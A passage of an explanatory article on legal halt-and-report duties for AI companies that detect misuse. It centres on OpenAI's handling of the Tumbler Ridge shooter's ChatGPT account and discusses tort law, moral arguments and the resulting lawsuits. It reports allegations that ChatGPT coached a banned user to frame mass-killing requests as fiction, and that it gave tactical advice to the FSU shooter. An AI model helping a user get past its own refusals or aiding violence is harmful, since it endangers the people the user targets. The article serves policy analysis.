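# Mandatory halt-and-report duties for AI developers and cloud hosts that detect misuse

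## What a halt-and-report duty is, and the case that put it on the agenda

A halt-and-report duty is a legal requirement on a company that finds someone using its artificial intelligence (AI) model, or computers it rents out, to do serious harm. The company must interrupt, restrict or suspend the service (the halt duty) and tell an authority about the misuse or its effects (the report duty). A law can impose either duty without the other. "Misuse" here means a person's use of a model or computing service to cause or prepare serious harm, including planned violence, cyberattacks and work on weapons. It excludes accidents and a model's own misbehaviour, although some reporting laws cover those too.

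Proposals for a report duty gained support in Canada in early 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had banned the killer's account eight months before the shooting but had not told the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was then 17. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described what followed in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers assessed whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer her to law enforcement. OpenAI concluded that she had broken the policies and shut the account, but did not refer her. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reported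 that the test for referral was whether a case involved "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company did not think this one did.

About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report that relied on anonymous sources and was summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that some of them urged the company to alert Canadian law enforcement. OpenAI explained its high threshold for contacting police by pointing to users' privacy and the distress officers can cause by arriving at someone's home unannounced, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

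On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot dead her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, killed five pupils and an education assistant, and killed herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) puts the number of injured at around two dozen.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, only after the attack. Once the killer's name was public, the company discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. O'Leary conceded that the company already had a system for catching banned users who come back, and that she had got past it.

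O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February, also said that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible "several months" earlier, so that reviewers could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. She wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new protocol if it discovered it today. "Several months" before late February most naturally means the autumn of 2025, after the ban and before the shooting. If so, OpenAI had criteria before the shooting that would have led it to refer this user, but apparently did not apply them to its older cases. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported on 5 March that the minister, Evan Solomon, wanted such a review, covering every message the company had flagged in the past year.

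OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter made public on 24 April. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the account", he wrote (Tumbler RidgeLines, *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). Four days later the company set out its policy in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). An earlier page, *Helping people when they need it most*, had said that the company "may refer" imminent threats to the police, while the new one says "we notify law enforcement". The test still includes the words "imminent and credible", but the company has changed how much a user has to reveal before reviewers may find that a case meets it.

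### What is established and what is not

OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the review, the ban, the lack of a police referral and the second account. Reports of the staff debate rely on the Journal's anonymous sources. According to Bond, the people suing OpenAI over the shooting allege that the company's investigators judged the user a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the department in charge of public relations overruled them. OpenAI disputes this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the head of that department had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not say what the investigators recommended.

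It is also unclear what the chats said. The magazine Mother Jones published what it says are extracts, without disclosing its sources. According to CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine says that OpenAI closed one account over mass-killing scenarios set in a real shopping mall, and that ChatGPT then advised the user, on her second account, to present such requests as fiction. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the logs made public with narrow redactions, so it should soon be possible to check the magazine's account.

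Nobody has shown that a referral would have prevented the attack, and the police already knew the household. Diab notes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that officers had made several mental-health calls to the home, that the shooter had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once, and that police had seized firearms there and returned them after their lawful owner petitioned. Diab argues that the professionals closest to the situation knew far more than OpenAI, which knew only what appeared in a chat window.

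His facts can also support the opposite conclusion. If OpenAI had referred the chats to police in June 2025, the police could have read them alongside a record of psychiatric crises and guns, context OpenAI lacked. The referral might even have affected the decision to return the guns. Lawyers for James Bryant, an American whom US prosecutors accuse of conspiring with the shooter, say that the RCMP returned the weapons while the two were corresponding, and that the shooter used one of them at the school. The RCMP had said in February that it had never seized the main weapon used at the school. Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* sets out the conflict. An FBI agent's complaint, covered in The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter’s guns, including ‘SKS’ once confiscated by RCMP* (2026), also describes one of the guns as previously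 confiscated. No court has tested these claims.

The dates give some support to OpenAI's caution. According to the FBI complaint, the shooter prepared with Bryant between November 2025 and the day of the attack. An officer who visited in June might have found a troubled teenager with violent fantasies and no plan, which is largely what the police had already found.

### Halting without reporting

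In June 2025 OpenAI halted the user's service by banning her account, but did not report her. A ban removes access only for as long as the user cannot get it back, and she got it back by opening another account. A ban also gives no information to anyone outside the company. A report does not itself remove access, but it informs people who, unlike a software company, have the power to visit a home, seek a warrant or object to the return of a gun.

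OpenAI's written policy also separates the two. Most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, involve only the company and the user. OpenAI investigates a much smaller set of cases more deeply and reports those that meet its "imminent and credible" test to the police. It can tighten or relax this policy as it likes, and a legal duty would remove some of that discretion.

### The parts of a duty

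A legislature that wants to impose a halt-and-report duty has to decide who owes it, what triggers it, what action it requires, who receives the report, how quickly, what happens to a company that fails to comply, and what protection a company gets if it acts in good faith. If a bill omits any of these, the company or a court has to decide it.

A halt-and-report duty could fall on a developer, a deployer or a cloud host. A developer trains a model and usually offers it as a service too. OpenAI was the developer in the Tumbler Ridge case and dealt with the user directly. A deployer, such as a firm that sells a homework tutor running on OpenAI's model, builds its own product on a developer's model and has its own users. A cloud host rents out the computers on which others train or run models, and it may never see a conversation. If a pupil described a planned attack to the homework tutor, a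 law addressed simply to "AI companies" would leave it unclear which of these businesses had to act, and each might assume that another already had.

The **trigger** is the fact or degree of belief that brings the duty into force. An actual-knowledge trigger is met only when the company knows of the misuse, not when it merely could have found out. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" is a lower trigger, met when the known facts would make a reasonable person suspect harm.

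The drafters must also specify what a company has to know or suspect. In June 2025 OpenAI knew what the user had typed and that it broke the rules, but did not know that she would attack a school. A rule requiring actual knowledge of violent content would therefore have bound the company, while one requiring actual knowledge of a real plan probably would not. Under a reasonable-grounds rule, a debate among a dozen worried employees would be evidence that the company had grounds. OpenAI's own test also required the danger to be imminent, which is hard to establish eight months before an attack.

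A lower trigger produces more false positives, meaning harmless users or conversations that a company wrongly flags as dangerous. Diab expects many of them. People ask chatbots to help with crime novels, play out video-game scenarios, or vent, and a company has little besides the words to judge by.

A halt duty can require a company to do as little as block an answer or as much as impose a lasting ban on a user. OpenAI's policy is to disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. A law that required only closing the offending account would have required no more than OpenAI did in June 2025.

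Lawmakers must choose which of two kinds of report to require. A police referral identifies a particular user to law enforcement. An incident report, the kind that incident-reporting statutes require, describes an event involving a model to a regulator and need not identify any user. A police referral about the June 2025 account could have led an officer to a house in Tumbler Ridge, while a regulator might have learned from an incident report only that OpenAI had banned someone for violent content.

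The police are the obvious recipient of a report, but not the only possible one. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house that reviews the reports and sends them on to law enforcement, according to OpenAI's child-safety report for early 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Canadian banks report suspicious transactions to a federal agency, the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre, which decides what to pass to the police. Diab discusses a similar body for violent chats, with trained threat assessors on its staff. He grants that it could reduce over-reporting, but objects that it would still be working from fragments of conversation, and that companies would still have to scan everyone's chats to supply them. The recipient can also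 be a private person. For example, OpenAI may notify the parents of a teenager who shows signs of acute distress, if parent and child have linked their accounts.

A deadline for the duty needs a starting point. At OpenAI, an automated flag goes to a trained reviewer and, in serious cases, leads to an in-depth investigation, and the deadline could run from any of these stages. Starting at the flag would make the company hurry its reviewers, while starting at the end of the investigation would let a slow investigation postpone the duty.

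Giansante objects that companies now set their own reporting thresholds and face no consequences for getting them wrong, so their incentives favour inaction. Diab fears that under a mandatory rule companies would refer doubtful cases to protect themselves, and the police would have to sort them. How much companies over-report would depend largely on the safe harbour, which protects a company from liability when it reports or acts in good faith. If the law punishes failure to report and protects only companies that do report, both provisions encourage more reporting. A safe harbour that also covered careful, documented decisions not to report would weaken that pressure, but it would also protect some of the decisions that critics of OpenAI want punished.

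### Four possible rules

Halting and reporting are separate acts, so a rule may require either one, both or neither. There are real examples of all four, although two are OpenAI's own policy, not law.

| Rule | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Halt only | OpenAI bans a user for violent content that falls short of an "imminent and credible" risk, as it did in June 2025 | Company policy |
| Report only | Canadian banks must report suspicious transactions to a federal agency, as Diab describes | Law |
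| Both | OpenAI revokes access and notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, under the policy that OpenAI published in April 2026 | Company policy |
| Neither | Canada had no clear legal framework for AI companies that detect dangerous behaviour, as Giansante wrote in May 2026 | Absence of law |

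## Why a company that detects misuse might be obliged to act

Where no statute specifies what a company must do about misuse it has found, tort law applies, the mostly judge-made rules on when one party must compensate another for harm. To win a negligence claim, the injured party must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. The Tumbler Ridge families say that OpenAI owed such a duty. OpenAI denies this, and the ordinary rule favours OpenAI.

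### The no-duty rule and its exceptions

Under the common law, which governs most of the United States and Canada, nobody has to rescue a stranger or stop one person from hurting another. A strong swimmer who watches a stranger drown is not liable to the family. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of the law that American courts often follow, says that realising someone needs help does not by itself create a duty to help. Under this rule, discovering violent chats in June 2025 did not by itself oblige OpenAI to act. Colin Doyle, a law professor quoted by LMU Newsroom, said of the Tumbler Ridge suits that the legal system generally "disfavors" holding a company liable for the independent acts of others.

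Some places have changed the rule by statute. Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms gives anyone whose life is in peril a right to assistance, and Vermont fines people who fail to give reasonable help. British Columbia and California keep the common-law rule.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group by letting it use their platforms. The US Supreme Court ruled for the companies. It observed that the relatives had identified no duty on communication services to cut off customers discovered to be using the service for illicit ends, though it allowed that such a duty might exist in some situations. The case arose under a federal terrorism statute, so it does not settle what state negligence law requires, but it weakens the argument that detection alone creates a duty to halt.

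The common law has exceptions, and a plaintiff suing an AI company needs at least one of them.

A special relationship is a tie that creates a duty to protect where none would otherwise exist. The tie can be between the defendant and the victim, such as a school and its pupil, or between the defendant and the dangerous person, such as a prison and its inmate. OpenAI had no particular tie to the people at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, so the victims' lawyers need to show a tie between OpenAI and the killer. A prison can hold someone in a cell, but OpenAI could only close an account, which gives it little control over a person with a gun. It would have much more control over a customer who was using the model to break into a hospital's computers, because closing the account would take away one of the tools used in the break-in.

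Someone who creates a danger, even innocently, must take reasonable care to keep it from hurting people. For example, a driver whose truck breaks down across a road has to warn traffic. Whether an AI company has this duty depends on what its model contributed to the danger. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a mother sued a social website whose recommendations and notifications had, she said, steered her son to a dealer who sold him fatal drugs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the site owed him no duty because features that treat all content alike had not created the risk. An AI developer will find that defence harder to use because a chatbot composes its own answers. But if the chatbot refused to help, or only let the user talk, its developer may have added nothing to the danger.

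The remaining exception covers people who undertake to protect someone. A volunteer who starts a rescue must take reasonable care, and is liable if carelessness makes the danger worse or if someone is harmed by relying on the help. OpenAI had built a system to find dangerous users and a process for referring them to the police, which looks like an undertaking. But the pupils could not have relied on a system they had not heard of, and an unfinished review left them in no more danger than no review would have. The argument for liability became a little stronger in April 2026, when the company announced that it does notify the police of imminent and credible threats. Parents or schools can now say that they relied on that promise. This exception creates a poor incentive, because a company that promised nothing would be safer from this kind of claim.

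### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect

The best-known American decision on special relationships is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman. The therapist notified the campus police, who detained Poddar, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her family. Poddar killed her about two months later, and her parents sued.

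The California Supreme Court first ruled in 1974 that the therapists had a duty to warn. On rehearing in 1976, it broadened the duty. Once a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, this can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The court was deciding whether the parents' claim could go forward and did not find anyone negligent. The case later settled.

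The same decision contains a ruling that helps OpenAI. The court held that the campus police owed Tarasoff no duty, even though they had been told of the threat and had detained Poddar, because they had no special relationship with either of them. So a company cannot owe a duty under *Tarasoff* merely because it knew of a threat and could have acted. It must also have a relationship with the user that resembles a therapist's with a patient.

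The decision protects only identifiable victims, though they need not be named. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, writes that Poddar had identified his victim by name, but the court's opinion describes an unnamed girl whom the therapist could readily identify. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a juvenile offender had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood if released. The county released him without warning anyone, and he killed a five-year-old within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because the threat could have referred to any of a large number of children.

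In 1985, California passed a statute limiting a therapist's liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 only permit therapists to disclose a threat, and four recognise neither. Some courts protect more people than California does. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), the Washington Supreme Court held that a psychiatrist may have to protect anyone the patient foreseeably endangers, and it allowed a claim over the killing of people the patient had not named as targets.

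The difference could decide a case like Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has told the court that none of the killer's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). If that is true, *Thompson* is a serious obstacle for the families even if they can show a special relationship. Under the Washington approach, they could still argue that OpenAI should have foreseen an attack on someone.

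### What an online service specifically knows

Unlike *Tarasoff*, which involved a professional and a patient, *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) involved a website owner. Internet Brands ran Model Mayhem, a networking site for models. Two men used the site to find women, lured them to fake auditions in Florida, then drugged and raped them and filmed the assaults. One victim sued as Jane Doe. Her claim relied on the allegation that Internet Brands had known about these particular men and their method for months before they contacted her, and had not warned the site's users.

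Internet Brands relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The Ninth Circuit rejected this defence. Doe said that the company should have passed on a warning based on information it had obtained from outside the site. It could have done so with a notice or an email, without removing a post or monitoring what members wrote. The court expressed no view on whether California law imposed that duty.

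The decision shows that a duty to warn can be separate from a duty to police content, and that Section 230 does not necessarily block a duty to warn. But it gives the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs limited help. Doe was a member of the site, so the company in that case at least had a relationship with the victim. It also knew of a pattern of past crimes, whereas OpenAI would have had to predict a crime from a user's words, which it found through its own monitoring.

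### Four moral arguments

A legislature can impose duties that judges have not, and it may do so for moral reasons. Four arguments for such duties come up repeatedly, and their strength differs between a chatbot user planning violence and a business customer running a cyberattack. The business customer reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's own software send requests directly.

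The argument from easy rescue runs:

1. Anyone who can prevent grave harm at little cost to themselves or others ought to do so.
2. A company that has detected misuse can sometimes prevent grave harm by closing an account or making a telephone call.
3. Closing an account or making a call costs little.
4. So the company ought to do it.

The philosopher Peter Singer defended a stronger version of the first premise in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), using the example of a passer-by who can save a drowning child by wading into a shallow pond. British Columbia's complaint against OpenAI makes the same kind of argument. The province's lawyers wrote, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

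In the violence case, the third premise is the doubtful one. Calling the police takes the company little effort, but an innocent user may open the door to armed officers, and a company that calls about one user has to call about everyone who looks equally dangerous. Closing the account does much less harm if the user is innocent, but as Tumbler Ridge showed, it may prevent nothing. The cyberattack case is closer to Singer's pond, because if the attacker's software depends on the model, cutting off access interrupts the attack at once. If the customer turns out to be a security firm testing a client's network with permission, the company can restore the account and apologise.

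The argument from unique knowledge is mainly an argument for reporting:

1. If only one party knows of a danger, nobody else can be expected to act on it, so that party has a stronger duty to act or to tell someone who can.
2. A company that detects misuse often knows something that nobody else does.
3. So it has a stronger duty to act or tell someone.

In the case of the user planning violence, the second premise is only partly true. At Tumbler Ridge, only OpenAI had seen the chats, but the police and doctors knew the killer's history, and nobody had both the chats and the history. In the cyberattack case, the company may have a list of the attacker's targets, some of whom do not yet know that their systems have been breached. It can warn them without judging whether the customer is sincere, because the break-in is already happening.

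Under this argument, a company that does not monitor its users escapes the duty because it has no unique knowledge. Anyone who relies on the argument must therefore also claim that companies ought to monitor their users, which requires reading or scanning a great many innocent conversations.

The argument from contribution depends on what the model did:

1. Someone who has contributed to a danger has a stronger duty to prevent the harm than a bystander has.
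2. The company's model helped or encouraged the user.
3. So the company has a stronger duty than a bystander.

The second premise is true of only some violent users. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports, from chat logs the magazine obtained, that ChatGPT gave tactical advice to the man accused of the 2025 Florida State University shooting just before the shooting began. If another user announced an equally deadly plan and the model only refused to help, the argument would give no reason to report that user, although the danger would be the same. The argument fits the cyberattack better, because a model that has written the intrusion software or run the commands has carried out part of the attack. The company cannot excuse itself by saying that the attacker might have succeeded with a rival's model, just as a getaway driver cannot excuse himself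 by saying that other drivers were available.

The last argument is about money:

1. A business that profits from an activity should bear the cost of controlling the harm that the activity predictably causes.
2. AI companies profit from offering powerful models to very large numbers of people, a few of whom will predictably misuse them.
3. So AI companies should bear the cost of finding and dealing with misuse.

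This is a good reason to make companies pay for trained reviewers or compensate victims, but it has little bearing on whether they should call the police. The company earns next to nothing from any one violent chatbot user. An API customer, however, usually pays by use, so a long cyberattack can run up a large bill, and a company that keeps charging after discovering the attack is making money from the crime.

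Canadian courts make a similar distinction for alcohol. In *Stewart v. Pettie* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that a bar owes a duty to other people on the road. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), it held that the hosts of a private party ordinarily owe no such duty. The court treated bars differently partly because they profit from serving drinks, but also because they are licensed and can watch how much each customer drinks.

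### Extending *Tarasoff* to AI companies

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, wants courts to build on *Tarasoff*. She argues mainly that a company with special knowledge of a serious threat, and some responsibility for the person who poses it, should have to protect the people at risk. She also argues that confidentiality is a weaker objection for AI companies than for therapists. *Tarasoff* requires a therapist to warn a victim even though the warning breaks a strict professional duty to the patient, and AI companies in the United States owe their users much weaker duties of privacy.

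That argument is sound as far as legal duties go. OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the United States and Europe already allowed it to give personal data to governments to protect the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. British Columbia uses this to answer OpenAI's claim that privacy counted against a referral. But many users confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist, and disclosure can harm them in the same way, even if privacy law gives their chats little protection.

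In an article for The Conversation, Lior proposes a narrow duty that would arise only after an automated system has flagged a user's behaviour and humans have reviewed it. It could begin with the most serious and credible threats. The company might then restrict the account, alert the authorities or contact someone the user had nominated for emergencies. Lior would consider extending the duty to users who threaten only themselves. She also thinks courts can more easily decide what a company knew and what it did next than whether a chatbot is a defective product.

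Lior herself raises several difficulties with the duty. Even trained clinicians predict violence poorly, and the people who review flagged chats are not clinicians. Violent talk online often names no victim, so it is unclear to whom the company owes the duty. Companies might also monitor less to avoid learning about misuse. She expects courts to reject such deliberate blindness, at least where a company has clear evidence that serious harm is already occurring.

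Lior's trigger makes this last difficulty worse. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son killed himself, and that Google never restricted the account. Lior thinks that so many flags could support a claim. But if no human at Google reviewed them, her narrower duty would never have arisen, so a company could reduce its obligations by employing fewer reviewers. To prevent this, a workable version would need to require some human review after a serious flag, or after enough flags.

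Other lawyers doubt that the comparison with therapists is valid. Bryan Choi of the University of Colorado Boulder says that, under current law, a chatbot does not have the special relationship with its user that a therapist has with a patient. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University says that therapists are licensed, trained to assess threats and bound by strict legal standards, while AI companies lack that expertise and professional accountability. TechCentral.ie reports both objections.

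Sharma's point raises a problem for negligence law. The *Tarasoff* court knew that therapists cannot predict violence reliably, so it required only the skill that other members of their profession ordinarily show. Chat reviewers have no such profession to set the standard. A court could instead hold a company to its own referral policy, but then a company with a demanding policy would run a greater legal risk than one with a lax policy. A statute or regulator could avoid this by setting a common standard.

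The objection is somewhat weaker when the company has already concluded that a user is dangerous. Tarasoff's parents alleged that the therapists had judged Poddar dangerous, so whether they should have done so was not at issue. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs similarly allege that OpenAI's reviewers found a credible threat and recommended calling the police. If they prove this, OpenAI would struggle to argue that its staff could not recognise a credible threat, but it could still dispute that it had a special relationship with the user.

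Scale raises a different objection. A therapist has dozens of patients, while a chatbot company may have hundreds of millions of users. The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. The lawyers mean this as an accusation, but the difficulty is real, because a company that reviews thousands of similar accounts has to apply a rule to all of them and will be wrong about many. That is a strong reason for a high threshold, but it does not show that a company should owe nothing when a case meets it.

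In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main tort for governing AI developers, but warns that fear of liability can discourage them from investigating and disclosing risks. He concludes that the country urgently needs regulation that applies before harm occurs, with government or neutral experts checking what companies do. In misuse cases, too, if courts hold companies liable based on what their reviewers write down, lawyers may advise the reviewers to write less. A statutory duty could instead require companies to look for misuse and keep records, whatever they find.

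### The lawsuits over failure to warn

The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old critically wounded by the Tumbler Ridge shooter, filed the first claim over the shooting in British Columbia in March 2026. It alleges that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of long-range planning for a mass-casualty event and did nothing, according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. In April, families sued in federal court in San Francisco, alleging negligence and a defective product. Thirty more plaintiffs had joined by early September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

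British Columbia and the local school district sued in the same court on 21 September. They bring eight claims, including negligence, product liability and aiding and abetting a mass shooting. They seek the cost of the emergency response and a new school, punitive damages, and a court order requiring changes to ChatGPT. Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026), a technology analyst who read the complaint, found in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that it relies on California law and that no court had applied the main duty it alleges to an AI company.

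By November OpenAI faced 41 suits over the shooting, all before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley. Mark Stacey, a plaintiff whose wife was killed, had invoked the *Tarasoff* duty on 29 October. OpenAI and Altman answered on 18 November that the duty does not apply because neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law (Field 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). According to Infobae, the company also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, and that ChatGPT is a "dynamic" online service and therefore not a product. It noted that the killer's use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November.

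The point about licences is a good answer to California's statute, which concerns psychotherapists, but a weaker one to the common law, because judges can recognise new special relationships. The California Supreme Court did so in 2018, when it held in *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom. The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT provided mental-health counselling and "pseudo-therapy", according to Courthouse News. If that is true, OpenAI's position implies that a business giving therapy without a licence owes the public less than a licensed therapist does, which a judge may be reluctant to accept.

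The fall in messages helps OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT drove the killer to act, since she used it much less in the three months before the attack. It does not help against the claim that OpenAI failed to warn, because the decision the families complain about was made in June.

In one of the suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people killed, alleges that ChatGPT should have been designed to "appropriately alert a human" that the police might need to investigate, according to FlaglerLive's *Victim's Family Alleges in Lawsuit that FSU Shooter Was 'Co-Conspiring' with ChatGPT*. She says that OpenAI failed to detect the danger, whereas the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say that it detected the danger and did not report it. A duty that begins with actual knowledge, or with Lior's human review, would not cover a failure to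 detect. The widow would need a duty to look for dangerous users, or a finding that the product was defective.

At least one survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued OpenAI (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). In September, OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026). In October, it added that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). By late November, it had asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

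*Doe v. OpenAI*, in a California state court, fits the existing exceptions better than any of the shooting cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* quotes the complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges that her former boyfriend became delusional while using ChatGPT and stalked her. She says OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated his account. A human reviewer allegedly restored it the next day, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and logs that named people he was targeting.

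She reported him to OpenAI in November 2025 and identified herself as his target. According to the complaint, the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised to take appropriate action and then did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial. No court has tested her allegations.

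If they are true, she avoids several of the problems that the Tumbler Ridge families face, because OpenAI knew from her who the victim was and had promised to act. She can say that she relied on that promise, and so invoke the exception for undertakings. She also claims negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone liable, for example, for lending a car to a driver they know is drunk. Applied to ChatGPT, the rule would support a halt duty, since the fault lies in continuing to supply the service. She also wants the court to order OpenAI to warn the other people named in the logs, which would be a report duty owed to private individuals.

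No reported ruling in these cases decides whether an AI company must warn people about a dangerous user. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes a suit by the mother of a boy who killed himself after using a companion chatbot. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the suit and said she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech. This weakens OpenAI's First Amendment defence, but the case concerned harm to a user, not to someone the user attacked. A federal judge in San Francisco allowed a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself to continue alongside a separate state case, but Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the decision was about whether the two suits overlapped.

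The Tumbler Ridge cases may leave California before Corley reaches the question of duty. OpenAI has asked her to send them to British Columbia, where damages would probably be much smaller, and she is due to hear the motion on 17 December. The province replies that OpenAI decided in California not to report. A Canadian court would probably start from *Childs*, which recognises a duty to act in a few kinds of situation, including where a business has implied responsibilities to the public at large. The plaintiffs would then have to show that running a chatbot carries such responsibilities.

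## How the obligation varies with the company's relationship to the user

Courts treat a special relationship as either existing or not, but a company's ties to its users vary much more widely. OpenAI may hold two years of one customer's conversations and her payment details, and know another user only by an ID that another business supplied. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home may never deal with its developer again.

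### What a continuing relationship adds

A company that serves the same person for months can learn things that no single message would reveal. A question about the layout of a school, which means little by itself, is more worrying after weeks of talk about guns and a grudge, and less worrying after weeks of drafting a thriller. A long history therefore helps a company both find dangerous users and clear harmless ones, but only if a person or a program examines it. It also weakens the excuse that reviewers had only a fragment to go on.

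The company can also stop providing its service. A shop can't take back a rifle it has sold when it learns what the buyer intends, but a chatbot company provides its service anew with each reply, so if it keeps replying once it knows of misuse, it is choosing to continue. Smith (2013), in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, made a general version of this argument, mainly about cars that stay connected to their manufacturer. He argued that as sellers gain information about, access to and control over their products and users, their obligations to the people those products endanger could expand, even after the sale. Continuing control is a good reason for a duty to halt, but it supports a duty to report only indirectly.

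Finally, the user may come to rely on the service for advice or companionship. Reliance can create obligations, but mainly towards the user. A company that has encouraged someone to depend on a chatbot should consider what happens to that person when it cuts them off. The user's reliance does not by itself mean that the company owes anything to a stranger whom the user threatens.

Reliance can even count against reporting. In *Tarasoff*, Justice William Clark dissented because he thought that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hold back in it, and that more violence would result. Similarly, if chatbot users expect the company to call the police, some could stop confiding, and the company would lose both its warning and its chance to direct them to help. How much this matters depends on whether the conversations do any good. Clark was defending psychiatric treatment, and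 conversations in which a chatbot goes along with a violent fantasy don't merit comparable protection. The objection is strongest for users who are in distress but have no plan for violence, and a high threshold for police referrals would prevent most of them from being reported.

### Accounts, companions and anonymous sessions

When a consumer account stores history, the developer has accumulated knowledge of the user, control over the account and often a user who relies on it. It can read past conversations, close the account and give the police whatever identifying details the user supplied. No other business stands between it and the user, so it is the natural party to act. OpenAI was in this position in June 2025.

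A companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner, differs mainly in how much people tell it and how attached they become. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, told Global News that he worried about people forming attachments to AI, which he thought was a harder problem to address than chatbots that encourage self-harm. An abrupt ban could take away a lonely user's main confidant just when the operator thinks the user is most dangerous. That is a reason to hand the user over to a human being rather than let the conversation continue. If the companion runs on another company's model, the companion's operator should act first because it knows the user.

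An anonymous session gives a company much less information. The company can see the current conversation and usually a network address, which police may be able to trace to a subscriber through an internet provider. It can end the session, but the user can open a new one in seconds. A duty to report would achieve little unless someone describes an imminent attack, in which case the network address could be very useful. The company can still refuse to answer and show the user a crisis line, and no one else can do either.

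### When another business stands in between

Suppose a pupil describes a planned attack to a homework tutor that runs on OpenAI's model. The pupil's words pass through OpenAI's systems, but only the tutoring firm knows the pupil's name and school, so neither company has everything the police would want.

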